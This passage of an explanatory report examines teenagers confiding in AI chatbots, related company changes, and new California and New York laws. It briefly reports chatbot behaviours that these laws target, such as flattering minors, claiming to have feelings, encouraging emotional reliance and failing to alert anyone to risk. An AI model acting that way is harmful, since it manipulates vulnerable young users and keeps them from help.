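It is less clear whether young people go on to seek help from a person. Many respondents in the Rithm survey said AI left them more ready to talk to people, and one of Liem's participants later did. But people who feel more ready may still not talk to anyone, and the Common Sense Media testers didn't examine whether teenagers follow a chatbot's advice to get help. A trial could settle this by randomly giving some teenagers a chatbot that encourages them to confide in someone, then checking a month later whether they had.

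### Which risks are lower

The belief that AI is less risky than people combines several claims, and they don't all have the same answer.

| Risk of confiding | Is it lower with a chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Someone you know judges you | Yes |
| Classmates hear about it or take sides | Yes, unless someone sees the chat |
| A friend gets tired of listening | Yes, but you lose the chance to grow closer |
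| A lasting record exists | No, compared with talking in person; unclear compared with texting |
| You get bad advice | Untested against friends or parents |
| You come to serious harm | Unknown |
| Nobody who can act finds out | No, unless the chatbot alerts someone or persuades you to |

Young people are mostly right about the social risks, which they know from experience. They are more likely to be wrong about privacy and about losing help, because those harms may not appear until much later.

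The answer also depends on what the young person would have done otherwise. The girl awake at 2 a.m. wasn't going to wake her parents, so her alternative to a chatbot was lying there worrying. A chatbot may well be the safer choice sometimes for a problem that mainly needs talking through. If an adult is threatening or abusing a child, confiding in a chatbot is safer only if it leads to help from someone who can stop the adult.

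## What parents, schools, companies and lawmakers are doing

Sixty-one percent of the young people in the Rithm survey said their parents rarely or never talk to them about AI, and 53 percent said the same of their teachers, so at least 14 percent and at most 53 percent rarely or never hear about it from either. When adults do bring up AI, they almost always talk about cheating, plagiarism and citing sources, according to KRDO's copy of The 74's article. Students can hear these warnings without any adult learning that they also ask ChatGPT about personal matters, such as a breakup.

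Parents report somewhat more conversation than young people do. In a fall 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, just over half of parents said they ever talk to their teen about chatbots, and roughly four in ten said they don't. The two surveys can both be right, because a parent who raised the subject once counts as talking in Pew's survey and probably as "rarely" in the Rithm Project's. Some parents may not raise it because they don't know their teen uses chatbots. Fifty-one percent told Pew that their teen does, but 64 percent of teens said they did.

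### Asking about more than homework

Rajesh, the student who consulted on the report, thinks adults should ask young people directly whether they use AI to process emotions, rehearse hard conversations or get support when they're struggling. Asking shows that the adult knows about such uses and "isn't going to freak out about it". Culver, the Rithm Project's founder, recommends that adults be curious rather than judge or shame young people, who tell her team that they are "navigating it alone".

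The team has also made materials for starting these conversations, including a free card game, The AI Effect, in which players discuss how AI supports or erodes human connection. In a tip sheet, Brookings (2026), a Washington research organization, recommends the game to parents and suggests asking teachers and counselors what they tell students about when to use AI to communicate. Brookings also describes it as a warning sign when a child regularly turns to AI for emotional support and hesitates to share feelings with peers or adults.

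This advice is sensible, but it seems to be untested. A trial would have to show that teenagers whose parents ask such questions later confide in them more. The advice also depends on how parents respond, because a teenager who expects ridicule has little reason to answer honestly.

### What companies have changed

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically gives users this version if they say they are in that age range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the teen version uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Parents can manage settings, set quiet hours and receive limited safety alerts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT For Teens With Stronger AI Safeguards*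 (2026).

Removing romantic language and implied feelings from chatbots should make teenagers who use them for homework less likely to become attached. But Kim and colleagues found that warmth appealed more to children who were anxious or had poorer family relationships, so the teenagers most likely to leave for a warmer app may be the ones who most need protection.

Age estimation software also mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose 10 percent of users are minors, and the software catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of adults. Out of every 1,000 users, it would put 90 minors and 45 adults in the teen version and leave 10 minors in the adult one. A stricter setting would catch more of those 10 but also flag more adults.

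Child safety experts said that OpenAI first had to prove it could be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). Seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens launched, Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk", and its testers found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

The alerts to parents may not be reliable either. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. With only four accounts, the true failure rate could be from about 7 to 93 percent, but the absence of an alert doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

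In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually, according to Fortune (2025). Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to the Australian regulator eSafety. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

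The Rithm Project ran its survey that same month, so its finding that 15 percent of young people have relationships with AI characters dates from just before or during the change. The share among minors may have fallen since then, or stayed the same if they moved to other apps. A follow-up study of Character.AI's former teen users could settle this, but none seems to have appeared.

Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Brinsa writes that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records can be transferred without asking users for permission again. The restriction that ended teenagers' access to the chat in 2025 stopped new disclosures but did not affect old ones, so a company they have never heard of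 could end up owning what they typed.

### The laws in California and New York

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break, according to the California Legislature's text.

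On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. The bill passed 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate. OpenAI also supported it, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

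New York followed on 28 October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law against "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. The full text is in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). An earlier New York law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech.

| | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York's new law |
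|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The same | Nearly any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses |
| Rules for minors apply | When the company knows the user is a minor | Unless the company has determined that the user is an adult | Unless the company has determined that the user is an adult |
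| Time | Break reminder every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day | No limit |
| Memory of past chats | No limit | Off by default | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours ago |

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companion apps. This matters because many young people who confide in AI use ChatGPT or a similar product. It also explains why companies care about exemptions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that tech companies have tried to get states to write safety rules that exclude some of their key products.

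The text of Adam's Law, published by CalMatters (2026), addresses several chatbot features that could lead to emotional reliance. Children can still tell a chatbot about a breakup, but companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from flattering a child excessively, claiming to have emotions, suggesting that the child needs to return often, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to an appropriate adult.

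The default limits apply even if no parent has linked an account, and only a parent can change them. Ordinary parental controls, by contrast, protect only children whose parents set them up, which parents who never mention AI to their children probably wouldn't do.

The time limits will mainly affect the heaviest users. A 15-year-old could talk to a chatbot for two hours every night and stay within the daily limit, as long as he took a break after the first hour. The limit also applies separately to each company, so he could then switch to another company's chatbot. Turning memory off may not achieve much either, since Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats barely affected adults' attachment over four weeks.

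Under the text, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. A company shouldn't notify the parent if that could put the child at risk of serious harm, and it has to tell the child about any notification. These conditions should help a queer teenager whose parents might react badly, though it's hard to see how a company would know what a family is like.

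There may also be a gap between the two California laws. SB 243's special rules for minors appear to end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin. Independent evidence on compliance will take longer, because companies already offering chatbots have until 1 January 2029 to complete their first safety audit.

New York's law goes further in regulating how a chatbot talks. State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. It bans twelve kinds of features for minors, including flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. In California, families can also sue over some violations.

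Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calls New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). In the same article, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, points out that several of the law's categories are vague and asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

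Two of New York's bans could prevent a chatbot from helping a child in trouble. One bars it from asking about a minor's emotions beyond responding directly to what the minor wrote, and the other bars it from using what the minor said about their mental health in an earlier session. Suppose a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an odd question about painkillers on Tuesday. A chatbot that follows the law literally might have to ignore Monday's conversation when it answers, although missing this kind of gradual sign was the main failure in the 2025 safety tests. California's law makes an exception for information necessary to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can issue further rules, and a similar exception would be a good first rule.

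The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the broad definition in an earlier version of New York's law covered homework, language-learning and accessibility tools. The final law exempts tools for research or technical assistance if they can't respond on other subjects. A narrow algebra tutor might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot with a study mode would not.

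### Washington

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders don't require the companies to change their products. The commission began a similar inquiry into social media in 2020 and took almost four years to publish its report. At that pace, the chatbot findings would appear in 2029.

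Congress has also been slow. In June 2026, senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, partly in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that these proposals conflict with a package the House has already passed, which several senators call "toothless". At the end of November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) was still calling for a legal duty of care, which would require chatbot companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

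In a June 2025 advisory on adolescents, the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for American psychologists, asked developers to build in boundaries around simulated relationships and to remind young users that they aren't talking to a person. In November 2025 it also warned against using chatbots as a substitute for professional care. Nobody has to follow these advisories, but California and New York later passed laws that closely resemble the first recommendation.

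### Whether to ban minors

Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. The best argument is that the apps performed badly in safety tests and have no proven long-term benefit for minors that would justify the risk. A ban is also much easier for parents to explain than a list of forbidden features.

Ambrose (2026) criticizes many of the nearly 100 state bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose argues that these bills copy approaches that failed with social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against specific, documented harms.

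Critics of bans also warn that teenagers will move to apps with fewer safeguards. This is plausible but unproven, because it isn't known how many would move or how much riskier those apps are. If those apps are three times as risky as the banned one, for example, a ban increases total risk if more than a third of users switch to them, assuming the rest stop using companions. If nearly everyone stopped or switched to something safer, a ban would reduce harm even if a few moved to a riskier app.

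A stronger objection to the ban is its scope. If it applied only to dedicated companion apps, it would mostly miss the 18 percent of Rithm respondents who use AI for emotional support, since they can do that with ChatGPT or Gemini. If it covered any chatbot that can act as a companion, minors would also lose chatbots that help them with subjects like chemistry. For general-purpose products, New York's approach of removing certain features for minors seems better to me, provided the state fixes the problem with warning signs. Apps designed solely for relationships with characters would have little left without those features, so for them the approach would be close to a ban.

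California may also end up nearly banning minors from some apps. A company that keeps minors out has to check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids the risk assessments, default limits and audits. For a small company with few young users, excluding them will often be cheaper than meeting those requirements.

### What schools can do about belonging

None of these restrictions changes how a young person feels about asking friends for help. A Private Processor who thinks her problems burden everyone will still think so after two hours with a chatbot, and she may then have nobody to talk to until the next day. Rules that make chatbots direct children to adults could help, but only if an adult will listen.

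The restrictions also protect only minors, who were probably a minority of the survey's respondents. A teen version of ChatGPT does not help the 24-year-old who went back to AI because people had tired of his complaints, or the lonely young people who rarely use AI, many of whom are from low-income households.

Fisher wants scrutiny of manipulative design, but she argues that attending to young people's offline social lives may do more for their safety than focusing on digital tools alone. She suspects that in the past year most schools spent far more time on cell phone bans than on finding out whom their students can turn to. ASCD's *Bots for Belonging*, written for educators by writers from the Rithm Project, likewise begins its advice with restoring schools as "places of genuine connection".

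The Da Vinci Schools network ran a pilot with the Rithm Project in which students from all its schools led discussions about AI, identity and belonging. The network's account, *Shaping the Future*, presents students' reflections, which can show that they took the subject seriously but not that any of them became more willing to confide in a friend.

There is better evidence that schools can influence belonging in general. In 2011, psychologists Gregory Walton and Geoffrey Cohen published an experiment with 92 first-year college students. In a session of about an hour, some of them learned that most students worry at first about whether they belong and that the worry passes. Over the next three years, Black students who had attended the session earned better grades than Black students in the comparison group. In 2023, Walton and colleagues published a much larger trial at 22 colleges. In it,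 a short online version of the session helped more students complete their first year full-time, but only where the college offered their group opportunities to belong.

That condition supports Fisher's view that communities have to change along with individuals. Telling a student that everyone feels lonely at first won't help much if nobody invites her to anything. Both trials involved college students and mainly measured academic results, so they can't show that a similar program would reduce a 15-year-old's reliance on AI.

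It may also be possible to correct the fear of being a burden. In experiments that Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake published in 2008, people who had to ask strangers for small favors expected to need about twice as many requests as they actually did. Those favors, such as filling in a questionnaire, are very different from listening to a friend's troubles again and again. But a school could try something similar by having students predict how a classmate will react to a modest request for help, then make the request and compare the reaction with their prediction.

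To find out whether any of this works, schools would have to ask students before and after whether they have someone to turn to. Fisher has promoted such measurement for a decade, and says it has often met with skepticism or apathy. These surveys may also be getting harder to run. A reader commented on her article that their state now has legislation forbidding "non academic" surveys of students, including questions about whether they feel they belong at school.
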